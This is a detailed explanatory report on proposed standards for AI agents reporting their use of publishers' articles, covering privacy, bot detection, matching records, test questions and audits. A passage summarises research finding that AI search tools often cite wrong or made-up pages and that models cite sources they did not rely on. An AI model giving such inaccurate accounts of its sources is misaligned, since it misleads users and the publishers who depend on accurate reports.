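The sample replies to publishers in the API reference include no text from the conversation, so a publisher that used OpenAttribution's service might not see the user's question even if the AI company sent it. The service would still hold whatever the company had sent. Under its policy, OpenAttribution keeps raw events for 24 months and daily totals indefinitely, and it promises not to sell the data or use it for profiling. A publisher that ran its own endpoint would receive everything directly from the AI company, and OpenAttribution's promises would not apply.

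OpenAttribution lets emitters choose the disclosure level they are comfortable with, but SPUR's profile lets a licence set a minimum level. A licence that set the minimum at "full" would oblige the AI company to hand over users' questions, even though the users had no part in the contract. SPUR's own sample licence requires only "minimal". Version 1.0 may restrict some of this, since SPUR reported stronger privacy protections after the consultation.

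An exact time can also help identify someone. Suppose the person with HIV reads the answer and clicks a link to another article about employment tribunals in the same newspaper. In the preview, the newspaper can see the time and session ID of that click. Its own website records the visit at almost the same moment, and if the reader is a subscriber, that record identifies them. The newspaper could match the two records and then use the session ID to find that this subscriber's conversation also drew on its HIV guide.

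Two optional features would make this kind of matching more powerful. An agent can include the IDs of earlier sessions, which OpenAttribution intended as a way to follow a shopper from research to purchase. For news, this could link one person's questions over weeks. Click tokens can let the site a user clicks through to look up every article the agent retrieved or cited in the session, including other publishers' articles. That lookup works only if the AI company and the publishers concerned have turned on sharing, which is off by default.

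Publishers already learn a lot about people who visit their websites, including their network addresses and the pages they read. Someone who reads the HIV guide on the newspaper's own site may reveal more than the event records would. But that person chose to visit the newspaper, while a chatbot user may not know that the agent is using the newspaper's articles.

### Reporting totals instead

Web advertising has a similar problem. Advertisers want to know which advertisements lead to sales, and the most direct way to find out is to track individual people across the web. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, is working on a method that gives advertisers only totals. Its working draft, *Attribution Level 1* (September 2026), has editors from Google, Meta and Mozilla.

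In this design, the user's browser records which advertisements it has shown. When the user buys something, the browser prepares an encrypted report that connects the sale to earlier advertisements. The shop's website collects these reports but can't read them. It passes them to an aggregation service, which checks that there are enough reports and that it has not counted them before. The service then sums the reports, adds random noise to the totals and returns only the noisy totals.

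The noise provides what mathematicians call differential privacy, a limit on how much the published result can depend on any one person. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's contribution, and let $M$ be the method that produces the noisy total. For every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

$\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. When it is small, the results are almost equally likely with or without that person's data, so nobody can learn much about the person from them.

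A common way to do this is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its width is the most that one person can add to the total, divided by $\varepsilon$. Suppose a scheme for AI agents counted at most 20 grounded answers per user each month and set $\varepsilon$ to 1. The typical error (the standard deviation) would be about 28 answers. That is a negligible 0.03% for a newspaper with 100,000 grounded answers, but more than half the total for a local site with 50.

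A large newspaper would have the same difficulty if it wanted separate figures for each article, day and AI agent, because many of the counts would be small. Each extra figure also reveals a little more about the people counted. W3C's draft addresses this with a privacy budget, which limits how much each browser can contribute to a site's results.

W3C's method would protect users from publishers but not from the AI company, which sees the whole conversation anyway. Publishers would also get only totals, without individual records to compare with their own logs, so they would have to trust the company's count or hire an auditor who could see the underlying records.

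As a compromise, a telemetry consumer could receive the individual events but show publishers only totals, with noise added to the small ones. The totals would be enough for most pricing, and withholding the events would prevent a newspaper from matching a click to a subscriber. Small publishers would lose the most because their figures would be the least accurate. The preview already gives publishers totals for each web address, but it also gives them the individual events.

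### When the reports go wrong

The noise in W3C's scheme has a known size, but W3C warns that lost reports, faulty code and mistaken fraud filters can add an unknown amount of further error. Content telemetry would have the same kinds of faults, and some of them would look to a publisher like a change in how much AI companies use its work.

**Duplicate events.** If the connection fails after a record arrives, the agent may get no reply and send the record again. The endpoint can discard one copy if both have the same `id`, but the sample records in OpenAttribution's guide for AI developers leave out the `id`. If a developer copied those samples, the publisher might see two records with the same article, event and time, and have no sure way to tell whether the article was used twice or the same record was sent twice.

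The local paper may also count one fetch as two retrievals if its CDN and the agent both report it and the agent attached no correlation ID. A sample summary in OpenAttribution's API reference lists 9,100 events from CDNs and 5,620 from agents, and gives their sum, 14,720, as the number of retrievals. OpenAttribution removes duplicates that share a correlation ID, but the summary doesn't show how many of the remaining events might be duplicates, so they could easily go unnoticed.

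**Lost events and broken sessions.** OpenAttribution's toolkit recommends a setting called "failSilently", which lets the agent carry on if a report fails. A user should not lose an answer because a newspaper's endpoint is down. But the publisher would see fewer uses, and if payment depended on the reports, it would lose money without knowing why. One sign of lost reports would be mismatched records, such as a citation with no grounding before it from an agent that normally reports both. The AI company could store failed reports and resend them later, which would make a reliable `id` even more important.

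One conversation can also show up as several sessions. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, in which each use of a tool is independent of the one before. The toolkit can join these uses into one session if the developer supplies the same conversation ID each time, but the ID is optional. Without it, if an agent searched three times in one conversation and loaded the same article each time, the publisher could see three grounded sessions instead of one. Later reports of a citation or click might not match any of those sessions.

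**Several agents sharing one fetch.** An AI company may divide a difficult question among several agents. If one of them fetches the local paper's investigation and passes it to four others, that makes one retrieval but perhaps five groundings. A publisher would see more grounded events than retrieved ones, as it would if the agent had used a cached copy for several people. If the publisher charged per grounded answer, the bill would then depend on how the company had organised its software. When it opens a session, an agent can report that another agent started it, so a publisher could at least count those sessions separately. The company could also attach its own conversation ID to all five, so that the endpoint could link them to one question.

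**Content from an outside search service.** If the agent gets the investigation from a search service or marketplace, that service can report the retrieval. The agent then reports grounding and any later events. The two can link their reports if the agent sends a correlation ID with its request and both record it.

This can still fail if the service keeps the article at its own web address. The local paper might never see a report that gives the service's address. Even a shared correlation ID might not produce a match, because OpenAttribution's rule also requires the same web address. OpenAttribution's *Marketplaces and networks* therefore asks these services to include the original article's permanent identifier, but few newspaper articles have one. For news, it would be simpler for the service to pass on the article's original web address and for the agent to use it in all its reports.

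## Receiving the reports: what a publisher has to set up

A publisher has much less to build than an AI company. The publisher puts a manifest on its website, proves that it controls the domain, chooses an endpoint and decides who may read the data. It can also record visits from AI bots without waiting for any AI company to take part. The documented steps come mainly from OpenAttribution's version 0.1 preview and the free hosted service that goes with it.

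### Claiming a domain

The publisher signs up with OpenAttribution and enters its domain. It needs no approval, unlike an AI company. OpenAttribution issues a random code, which the publisher copies into its manifest. The local paper's manifest might look like this:

```json
{
  "openattribution": {
    "version": "0.1",
    "telemetry_endpoint": "https://reports.example/events",
    "verification": "oa-verify=0d6c1f7e-93a4-4c58-b1de-5f20a7c6e914"
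  }
}
```

OpenAttribution then fetches the file and checks the code. Without this step, a rival could register the local paper's domain and read its figures. According to OpenAttribution's *Troubleshooting*, a publisher can instead put a code in a tag on a web page or in its DNS records, the public directory entries for its domain. A DNS change can take a few hours to spread, but this method helps a publisher whose web host won't serve the manifest.

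Newspapers often have both a login page and a bot check in front of their sites, and either can also stop OpenAttribution from fetching the manifest. A publisher that blocks bots would have to leave this file open to them, or AI agents couldn't find out where to send their reports.

Publishers also need to check the endpoint address. In May, OpenAttribution moved incoming reports to a new address, but the sample manifest in its guide still has the old one, and events sent there don't reach the publisher's dashboard. Copying the old address would do little harm at first, because the guide lists AI agents' use of the manifest as a future step.

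### Choosing an endpoint and controlling access

A manifest can list only one endpoint per domain. The publisher can use OpenAttribution's hosted service or a competing one, or run its own server with OpenAttribution's free software. To switch later, it has to change the address in both the manifest and its bot-detection software, and download any old records it wants to keep.

Access requires an API key, which works only for domains the publisher has verified. OpenAttribution's *Authentication* describes separate permissions for sending events and for reading them. Giving the bot-detection software a key that can only send would be sensible, because anyone who stole the key couldn't read the publisher's data.

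### Recording bot visits on Cloudflare

Cloudflare lets its customers run small programs, called Workers, on the machines that answer requests for their sites. OpenAttribution publishes a free Worker that turns visits from AI bots into retrieved events. OpenAttribution's *Cloudflare* guide describes how it works:

1. A bot requests an article, and the Worker returns the page as usual.
2. The Worker checks whether the visitor looks like an AI bot.
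3. If it does, the Worker writes a retrieved event in the same format that an AI company would use. It includes the name the bot gave and the network and country the request came from.
4. The Worker sends the event after the bot has received the page, so the reporting doesn't slow the site down.

OpenAttribution's *Quickstart* gives a set-up time of about five minutes. That seems realistic only for someone who already knows Cloudflare and is comfortable typing commands. Matomo's *Install AI chatbot tracking*, a guide to a similar feature in a web analytics tool, recommends involving a developer.

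How well the Worker recognises bots depends on the publisher's Cloudflare plan. On the free and Pro plans, it compares each visitor's name with a list of about 40 AI bots, according to *Quickstart*, but according to the Cloudflare guide it relies on Cloudflare's own detection. Enterprise customers also get a score for how likely each visitor is to be a bot, and a category for bots that Cloudflare has verified. The Worker uses the category to label each visit as training, search indexing or inference (fetching a page to answer a user's question). These labels would help a publisher that wants to refuse training but allow live answers.

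Delivery networks may give the same bot different labels. Fastly divides AI bots into crawlers and fetchers, and OpenAttribution's *Fastly* guide maps every crawler to training. A bot that builds a search index would probably count as "search" on Cloudflare and "training" on Fastly. But the guide's sample record gives GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, the label "inference".

### What the Worker misses and miscounts

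Like the publisher's own logs, the Worker misses cached copies, articles that come through a middleman and everything after the fetch.

Some bots also look like ordinary visitors. According to OpenAttribution, OpenAI's Operator presents itself as the Chrome browser and Grok presents itself as Safari. Google collects training text under the name of its search crawler, Googlebot. OpenAttribution expects Cloudflare's Enterprise detection to catch all of these, but this is doubtful for Google, because recognising Googlebot doesn't reveal whether Google wants the page for search, training or both.

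The dashboard can also record AI bot visits that never happened. To test the Worker, OpenAttribution has the publisher request one of its own pages under GPTBot's name. The dashboard then shows a GPTBot visit that OpenAI never made, and anyone else could create the same false record. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would prevent this by having the bot's operator sign each request with a secret key, so that the delivery network can check the signature. Google is experimenting with it, but most AI agents don't sign their requests yet.

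The sample code for Enterprise customers overcounts in other ways:

- It treats every verified bot as an AI bot. Ordinary search crawlers are verified bots too, and the code labels any bot without an AI category as "training".
- It reports every file that a bot requests, so fetching the site's logo counts as a retrieval.
- It reports failed requests as well as successful ones. *Quickstart* lists the response status among the recorded details, which would let a publisher remove the failures, but the sample leaves it out.

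A publisher could fix most of this by running the Worker only on article pages and keeping only visits with an AI category. Another sample in OpenAttribution's Cloudflare guide is riskier. It is a rule that blocks any verified bot that doesn't send a correlation ID. This would block search crawlers, so a newspaper that copied the rule could disappear from search results.

Cloudflare already gives its customers figures on AI crawlers (Cloudflare, *Analyze AI traffic*, 2026), so a publisher with one site on Cloudflare would gain little from the Worker until AI companies send reports to compare with its own. A group whose sites use several delivery networks would benefit more clearly, since a common format would let it add up visits across them.

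*Quickstart* describes Cloudflare as the quickest route and lists integrations for Fastly, Akamai, CloudFront and others as in progress. Fastly customers can already stream their logs to an endpoint, but this method identifies bots only by name and can't distinguish training from live use.

Many small news sites run on WordPress, and OpenAttribution's *WordPress* guide describes a plugin that requires no code. It would add each article's title, author and categories to the record, so an editor could see which subjects attract AI bots without working them out from web addresses. The guide includes installation instructions, but *Quickstart* lists the plugin as unfinished. The plugin would also miss visits that a delivery network answered from its own copy, because those requests would never reach WordPress. Until the plugin is ready, a small site can put a free Cloudflare account in front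 of its server, which adds less than a twentieth of a second to each request.

### Reading the figures

OpenAttribution's service gives publishers several views of their data, which they can filter by date and domain.

| View | What it shows | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| By event type | Total retrievals, groundings, citations and so on | How often do AI agents use our work without crediting it? |
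| By reporting party | Events from the publisher's server, its delivery network, marketplaces and AI agents | How much of this could we have found out for ourselves? |
| By AI agent | Events and sessions for each agent | Which AI company should we approach about a licence first? |
| By article | Events and sessions for each web address, and the date of the latest event | Which subjects do AI agents draw on most? |
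| Individual events | The time, article, agent and type of each event | Has this agent fetched the story since we corrected it? |

For now, a publisher would see little except retrievals. The totals in the sample replies in OpenAttribution's API reference include only retrievals. These are a weak guide to what a newsroom should cover, because a crawler may fetch a page repeatedly without anyone having asked about it. They could still help an editor who has corrected a serious error. If an agent hasn't fetched the page again since the correction, any copy it holds is probably the uncorrected version.

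The summaries also give each agent's total number of events without separating citations from groundings, and each article's figures without showing which agents used it. A publisher preparing to negotiate with OpenAI would want both breakdowns, and would have to work them out from the individual events, which arrive 100 at a time by default. The sample publisher would need 148 requests to get all 14,720 of its events, which is easy for a program but impractical by hand.

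A publisher without a developer could ask an AI agent to write the program. OpenAttribution provides its technical reference as a single file for this purpose. Someone on the staff would still have to understand the counts well enough to notice if, for example, half of the "AI visits" came from a search engine.

### Letting a partner read the data

A publisher can also hand the analysis to a measurement partner, such as an analytics firm or an affiliate network. OpenAttribution's *Measurement partners* explains the procedure. OpenAttribution first approves the partner, usually within a working day or two. The publisher then enters the partner's ID in its dashboard, and access starts immediately. Only the publisher can withdraw access. The partner could then read nothing more, but it would still have anything it had already downloaded.

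The partner sees everything the publisher sees, including individual events. As documented, the grant has no setting to limit the partner to totals, certain dates or one newspaper in a group. A publisher that wants outside help with one title might therefore have to share the figures for all its titles, unless it has registered them separately.

A partner with several clients could combine their records to see more of a session than any one publisher could. If all four publishers in the example of the mayor's resignation used the same endpoint and partner, the partner could match the session ID across their records and find that the agent had loaded four articles, half of them from the local paper. OpenAttribution doesn't combine publishers' data itself, but it allows partners to do so. Because the newspapers compete, they would need to agree on what the partner could pass on.

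### Which vendors support the standard

Publishers that already use a company to control or sell AI bots' access to their sites might not have to install anything if that company adopted the standard. Buttle told Digiday in July that three startups, TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, had said they planned to build the five events into their products. TollBit's system can redirect AI bots from a Fastly customer's site to a paywall, so it is well placed to record what they fetch.

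Langer counts the three as committed implementers, but it is unclear whether any of them had released an implementation by December. In the October announcement that Sweeting quotes, SPUR said it was still working with industry partners on implementation and proofs of concept.

Even a finished product would need the AI company's reports to show groundings and citations. By itself, it could report only retrievals and sometimes clicks.

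### A national newspaper and a local site

A national newspaper group probably has engineers who can correct the Worker's sample code, and it may already pay for detailed bot detection. It should expect some running costs. Siteline, whose tracking of AI visits also uses Cloudflare Workers, says the free allowance is 100,000 Worker requests a day. With OpenAttribution's suggested settings, the Worker runs on every request, including requests from human readers. If each page loaded 20 files from the same domain, 5,000 page views would use up the allowance. Restricting the Worker to article pages would make the allowance last much longer, but a national site would almost certainly still exceed it.

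The group could also run its own endpoint and keep its figures to itself. The software is free, but the group would have to store and secure the data, keep the server running, and give access keys to every AI company that wanted to report. Even then, it might still depend on an intermediary, because the SPUR Coalition's preview profile routes AI agents' reports through a telemetry consumer. Its own endpoint would give it the most control over records of bot visits, which it could collect anyway.

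For a local site with one part-time developer, the hosted service is the obvious choice because it is free and the site is unlikely to have enough data to justify anything more elaborate. OpenAttribution warns that a site with modest traffic might see only a handful of retrievals a day. At five a day, the site would have about 150 events a month spread over all its articles, too few to show much about which subjects AI agents retrieve most. The dashboard could also be empty even if bots had visited, because a Worker with a missing key drops its reports without any warning on the site.

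The local paper would depend entirely on OpenAttribution to keep the service free and running. It could reduce that risk by downloading its records every few months. A marketplace or affiliate network could also handle much of the set-up, since OpenAttribution lets them register publishers whose domains they have already verified. If neither option appeals, the paper could publish the manifest now and wait to set up the Worker until an AI company starts sending reports.

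## Checking that the reports are true

A publisher that records bot visits can compare its records with an AI company's reports, but only for retrievals, because the later events happen mostly inside the AI company's systems. The AI company counts these events and may also have to pay for them, so it could save money by leaving some out. Reports from honest companies need checking too, because a fault in the reporting software can lose as many events as deliberate omission.

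SPUR's draft acknowledged the problem. According to Langer, its only built-in way to confirm a report covers retrieval.

### What evidence exists for each event

| Event | Evidence from outside the AI company | What that evidence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Logs of the publisher's server or CDN, or a marketplace's records | Copies from a cache or a middleman |
| Grounded | Almost none, except a test answer containing a fact that only one article had | Articles that left no trace in the answer |
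| Cited | Test answers | Other users' answers |
| Presented | Test answers, and visits from readers who clicked a link | Links that other users saw and didn't click |
| Engaged | Visits from readers who clicked a link | Copying, expanding and sharing |

A newspaper can check an agent's reports against the clicks it receives. If a reader follows a link from an AI answer, the agent must have shown that link to someone, so there should be a presented event for it. Suppose 2,000 readers arrive at a newspaper's site from one agent in a month, and the newspaper can find presented events for only 1,900 of the links they followed. Some of the other 100 readers may have got the link from a friend who copied it, but a gap of 5% would justify asking the company about it. This check costs almost nothing and covers real users, but it can't detect a company that reports every link users click and leaves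 out some of the rest.

Grounding is the hardest event to check. Suppose only the local paper has independently reported the value of the mayor's building contract, and an AI answer gives the figure without naming a source. The agent probably loaded the paper's article, but it could have loaded someone else's rewrite, or, if the story is old enough, the model could have learned the figure in training. If the answer contains nothing distinctive from the article, nobody outside the AI company can tell whether the agent loaded it.

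### Matching two records of one retrieval

An agent can attach a code, called a correlation ID, to a page request so that the publisher can match its own record of the fetch with the agent's. OpenAttribution describes a match as "one retrieval, two independent witnesses", which is fair if the publisher's own CDN made one of the records. But the agent decides whether to send the code. Without it, according to OpenAttribution's guide for AI developers, nobody can use the publisher's logs to confirm the agent's report.

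This is slightly overstated, since a publisher could still match records by page, bot and time. Matching would work well for an old article that bots fetch twice a day, but badly for a breaking story that they fetch forty times a minute.

The preview documents also give two names for the code's header. The guide for AI developers uses "OA-Telemetry-ID" and the OpenAttribution glossary uses "Content-Telemetry-ID", which is probably the newer name. If the agent sent one and the CDN looked for the other, their records wouldn't match even though both had followed the instructions.

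The invented sample data in OpenAttribution's API reference, with 9,100 retrievals reported by CDNs and 5,620 by agents, show what a publisher would have to sort out. If $m$ of the agents' reports describe fetches that a CDN also recorded, the number of separate retrievals is

$$9{,}100 + 5{,}620 - m.$$

The number of distinct fetches could range from 9,100, if every agent report matches a CDN record, to 14,720, if none does. At least 3,480 of the CDN records (38%) have no agent report. The AI companies may have hidden those fetches, but there are several other possible explanations.

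| Mismatch | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| CDN record, no agent report | A crawler was collecting text for training or a search index, so there was no conversation to report | Sort the visits by the bot's purpose |
| CDN record, no agent report | The request failed, fetched only an image, or came from someone using the bot's name | Keep successful requests for articles from network addresses the company has confirmed |
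| CDN record, no agent report | The report got lost or arrived late | Wait a few days, then see whether the gaps fall around an outage |
| CDN record, no agent report | The company left out the retrieval | See whether gaps remain after the other checks, and in which products |
| Agent report, no CDN record | The agent used a cached copy or a search service | Look for a grounded event marked as cached, or ask the company for its source |
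| Agent report, no CDN record | The CDN took the bot for an ordinary reader | Search the full server logs for a visit to that page at that moment |
| Agent report, no CDN record | The agent sent the same report twice | Compare the record IDs |

Suppose the publisher finds that 2,900 of the CDN's records are visits by training and search crawlers, and another 700 are failed requests, images and impostors. That leaves 5,500 fetches for live answers. If 4,900 of those match an agent report, the other 600, or about 11%, are unexplained. Conversely, 720 agent reports have no CDN record, and cached copies could account for all of them.

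The two corrected totals would be 5,500 from the CDNs and 5,620 from the agents. A publisher that compared only these totals might conclude that the AI companies were reporting everything, because the cached copies would more than make up for the 600 missing reports. The publisher therefore has to match the records one by one.

The publisher could then divide the 600 by company and date. If they all came from one afternoon, a reporting system probably failed. If 550 came from one company over several weeks, the publisher should ask that company about them. The cause might be an old version of its phone app that lacked the reporting code. The pattern could show where the reports went missing, but not whether anyone withheld them deliberately.

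OpenAttribution's service may not give publishers enough information to do this. The sample data list three agents, with 6,200, 4,100 and 4,420 events. These add up to 14,720, so each figure must combine CDN records with the agent's own reports, which hides any difference between them. The sample record of an individual event leaves out the correlation ID and the party that reported the event. A publisher that wanted to match the records itself might have to run its own endpoint.

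### When a search service fetches the article

Many AI developers get pages through a search service such as Exa or Parallel, which can remove the only independent evidence of a retrieval. Using a search service is cheaper than running a crawler and isn't in itself a way of avoiding publishers.

Suppose a search service's crawler copies the local paper's investigation on Monday. On Thursday a user asks an AI agent about the mayor, and the agent queries the service and gets back the stored text. The paper's log shows only the search service's visit on Monday. That visit could have led to no answers or to 50,000 answers from a hundred AI companies. The agent can send a correlation ID with its query, but the ID goes only to the service, not to the paper.

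The paper would then have to rely on what the two companies told it. The search service knows which customers received the article but not what they did with it. The AI company knows what its agent did. If both sent reports, the paper could compare them, which would reveal a mistake by either one. The comparison would be less reassuring if both had a reason to underreport, for example because the service wanted to protect a large customer. If neither sent reports, the paper would know only that its facts had appeared in someone's answer. A service can also buy its results from another service, in which case the paper would need that company's records too.

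A publisher can sometimes work out which service supplied an article to an AI agent by publishing a new page, asking the agent about it soon afterwards, and checking which visitors had fetched the page by then. If the agent's own bot never came but one search service's crawler did, the text probably came from that service. This works for pages with little traffic, but a popular story would have had too many visitors to single one out, and other sites would already have copied it.

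Academic publishers face the same difficulty. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that one of COUNTER's top priorities is bringing outside AI providers and third-party tools into a shared reporting system.

### Fingerprints, signatures and verified bots

In the preview, an agent can attach a hash, a kind of fingerprint of the article, to its citation report. The hashing method, SHA-256, turns any text into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a different string. The publisher can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare the two.

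The hash would help in a dispute over which version of an article an agent used. Suppose a newspaper corrected a false claim at noon and an agent repeated the claim at three o'clock. If the agent's hash matched the morning version, the agent had used an outdated copy. If it matched the corrected version, the model had made the mistake itself. The newspaper would need to have kept every version of the article to check this.

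The hashes may rarely match. Agents usually strip out menus and advertisements before they process a page, and a difference of one space changes the hash. OpenAttribution's guide says only that the hash is of the content the agent processed, so publishers and AI companies would have to agree on how to clean the text. Even a matching hash shows only that the company had the text, not that the answer depended on it.

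A company can sign its reports too, much as Web Bot Auth would have bots sign their page requests. In the preview, the company's manifest can include the public key for checking the signatures. A valid signature shows that the report came from the company and that nobody, including the service that passed it on, has changed it since, so the company couldn't later deny having sent it. But as Langer notes, SPUR's draft states that a signature does not prove that an event happened or that the company reported every event it should have.

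Hashes and signatures could be more useful when applied to a company's records as a whole. If the company sent publishers a signed hash of its complete internal log each night, an auditor could confirm months later that nobody had altered the log. Web browsers rely on a similar system, Certificate Transparency, to detect improperly issued website certificates. The nightly hash wouldn't reveal an event that the company had never logged.

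OpenAttribution drafted an Agent Identity and Manifest Standard to make agents' identities verifiable, and moved it into the telemetry specification in May. If an agent could prove its identity both when it fetched a page and when it sent a report, a publisher could safely discard visits from impostors using its name. That would remove many false alarms from the comparison with the CDN's records. It would not identify a bot that presented itself as an ordinary browser.

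### Asking test questions

To check citations, a publisher's staff can ask the AI agent questions that the newspaper's articles should help to answer. They save each answer that cites the newspaper and look for the matching cited event in the reports. If there isn't one, the reports have omitted that citation.

Suppose the company omits a fraction $p$ of citations at random. The chance that all of $n$ test citations appear in the reports is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of finding at least one omission is

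$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To make this at least 95%, the publisher needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If the company omits 5% of citations, $n$ is 59, and if it omits 1%, $n$ is 299. These values are roughly 3 divided by the omission rate. Here $n$ counts only answers that cite the publisher. If the agent cited the newspaper in one answer out of five, the staff would have to ask about 300 questions to get 59 such answers and about 1,500 to get 299.

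If all 59 citations appear in the reports, the publisher can be fairly confident that the omission rate is below 5%. If one is missing, the publisher knows that omissions happen but has little idea how often. Estimating the rate takes a much larger test, and even 1,000 citations with 50 omissions would give a 95% range of about 3.6% to 6.4%.

The calculation's least realistic assumption may be that omissions are random. If the company's voice assistant produced 5% of all citations and reported none of them, a publisher could run thousands of tests on the website and never find an omission. The publisher would need to test each product separately, and each country and language if the software differs between them.

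The answers also have to be independent of one another. Asking the same question 59 times mostly tests one path through the software. The company also has to treat the test like any other conversation, but it might recognise the test if one account asks 300 questions about one newspaper in an afternoon. Spreading the questions over many ordinary accounts and several weeks would make that less likely.

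Matching an answer to its report could be harder than getting the answer. For a little-read article, the time and web address would be enough. For the day's main story, dozens of other users might have received a citation within the same few seconds, and a publisher could easily mistake one of their reports for the missing one. If a telemetry consumer showed publishers only totals to protect users, publishers couldn't do the matching themselves, so the consumer would have to do it.

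Testers can check presentation in the same way, and can click, copy or share to see whether the agent reports those actions too. The publisher should subtract its own tests from the totals, especially if it bases charges on them. Test questions are little help in checking grounding, because testers can't see what the agent loaded.

### When the answer cites the wrong page

A complete report can still credit the wrong publisher, because an AI agent can make mistakes in its citations. *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025), by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity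 to 94% for Grok 3.

Many of the errors would have sent a report to the wrong place. Some tools linked to a republished copy on another site instead of the original. If an agent cited a copy on a news portal, the portal would receive the event. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 had links that led to error pages. If an agent reported citing a made-up address on the newspaper's site, the newspaper would receive an event for an article that didn't exist.

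The researchers also found that Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles whose publishers had blocked its crawler. Perplexity may have ignored the block, or it may have found the text in a copy elsewhere or through another company. A publisher couldn't tell which from its own logs alone.

Few people use a chatbot to identify an article from an excerpt. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used more ordinary questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers. The BBC is a founder of SPUR, and the judges knew they were assessing companies that use their employers' work, so the exact figure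 depends partly on their standards.

Both studies tested systems from the first half of 2025, so their error rates are out of date, but the kinds of error they found still matter for the standard. A test that only compares the answer with the report would pass a wrong link if the company reported it accurately. To catch the error, the tester would also have to open the link and check that the page supports the answer.

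### Whether the model relied on the article

Even a link to the right page doesn't prove that the model got its facts there. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a source that happens to support it.

Wallat and colleagues tested for this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They had a model answer questions using a set of documents and cite the ones it used. They then inserted a statement from the model's answer into a document it hadn't cited, and ran the model again. The model had already made the statement without that document, so if it now cited the document, this suggested that it was finding support for something it would have written anyway. Up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way. That is the highest figure from an experiment with one model and artificially altered documents, so it shouldn't be used as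 an error rate for commercial AI agents.

The Cambridge workshop described by The Scholarly Kitchen separated attribution inside a model from attribution in a system built around retrieval. The second is much more tractable, because an engineer can remove an article from the context and see what happens to the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed a method for this in *ContextCite* (2024). They removed random selections of the sources many times, and each time measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer. They then fitted a simple formula,

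$$\hat f(v)=b+\sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\hat f(v)$ is the predicted likelihood of the answer, on a logarithmic scale. The weight $w_i$ is a measure of how much the answer depended on source $i$. They found that about 32 such trials were often enough, even when there were hundreds of sources.

Removing several sources at once matters for news, where articles often repeat one another. Suppose the local paper and the national paper both report the mayor's resignation. Removing either story alone would leave the answer unchanged, so both would appear to contribute nothing. Random removals sometimes take out both stories, and the formula would then give each of them about half the credit.

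A publisher can't run this test because it has neither the context nor access to the model's probabilities. The AI company could, but 32 extra runs for every answer would be far too expensive. It could instead test a random sample of answers, or let an auditor do so, to estimate how many grounded events involved articles the model needed. The estimate wouldn't measure what those articles were worth, because a short confirmation and a year's investigation could get the same weight.

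### Outside audits

Only someone with access to the company's internal records can check grounding properly. An auditor could draw a random sample of real conversations, see which articles the agent loaded, and check that each one produced a report. By the same formula used for test questions, if the company omitted 1% of grounded events at random, a sample of 299 grounded events would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. A sample from all the company's products would also include the voice assistant, which a publisher might forget to test.

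The auditor would have to see private conversations, or at least records derived from them, so the company would need strict limits on what the auditor could keep. The auditor would also have to confirm that the sample came from the full records. If the company's software failed to log some conversations, they would be missing from both the reports and the audit. Test questions could help reveal such gaps, because the auditor could check whether the test conversations appeared in the log.

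When Langer raised these problems, Buttle pointed to audit rights in licences and to intermediaries that would check the reports for publishers. He compared the licensing market to online advertising, where verification companies helped to reduce widespread fraud. The comparison only partly holds, because advertisers can often place a verification company's code in the advertisement to measure what appears on the page. A publisher can't put code into an AI company's chatbot, so its intermediary would see little more than the publisher does unless the AI company gave it access.

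Academic publishing may be a closer precedent. COUNTER requires publishers that follow its rules to have their usage reports independently audited. But those publishers are sellers reporting to libraries how much their journals are used, so they would benefit from inflated counts. An AI company would be a buyer reporting to a seller and would benefit from undercounting, so an auditor would mainly have to look for missing events, which are harder to find than invented ones.

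For now, Langer regards the numbers as "directional intelligence, not invoice-grade truth". That seems right for grounding, but it may be too pessimistic for citations from a company that lets publishers run large tests, and for retrievals that a CDN has also recorded.

### SPUR's technical committee

SPUR left verification out of version 1.0 and gave it to a technical committee on "auditing and evidencing". Abu-Fadel reported that the committee would first meet on 15 October 2026 and consider how publishers can assess the signals they get from AI systems.

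The software company FuzeBox AI is a founding co-author of the coalition's technical committee, whose task is to define how publishers can independently confirm AI companies' reports, according to *FuzeBox AI Named Founding Co-Author of SPUR Coalition Technical Committee* (2026). Built In Vancouver's company profile, *FuzeBox AI, Inc*, describes a platform that connects a business's data, AI models and workflows, for customers in media, finance and healthcare. The profile mentions governance tools but no auditing of other companies' AI systems. A software supplier can bring useful technical knowledge, but it may also benefit if the committee recommends checks that require software like its own.

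The committee appears to have published nothing by early December. Sweeting, writing four days after the planned meeting, discussed the standard and SPUR's new Licensing Advisory Board but mentioned no result from the committee. The board's stated aims include making sure that "use can be measured", so its work may overlap with the committee's. An audit rule would need the AI companies' agreement because they hold the logs. SPUR invited five of these companies to join the board, but none had confirmed by early October.

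## Turning reports into licence terms and payments

Complete and accurate reports would not by themselves oblige an AI company to pay anyone. SPUR's standard sets no price, gives no permission to use an article and has no formula for calculating what an AI company owes. A publisher could learn from the reports that an agent used its articles in 40,000 answers, but it would have no price to apply to that number. It needs a licence that makes the reports compulsory and sets a price for the uses they record.

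### Making reports a condition of the licence

In the preview, a publisher can require a minimum level of reporting in a licence but not in a manifest. The SPUR Coalition's profile therefore puts the publisher's requirements in the licence and practical details, such as the keys for checking signatures, in the manifest.

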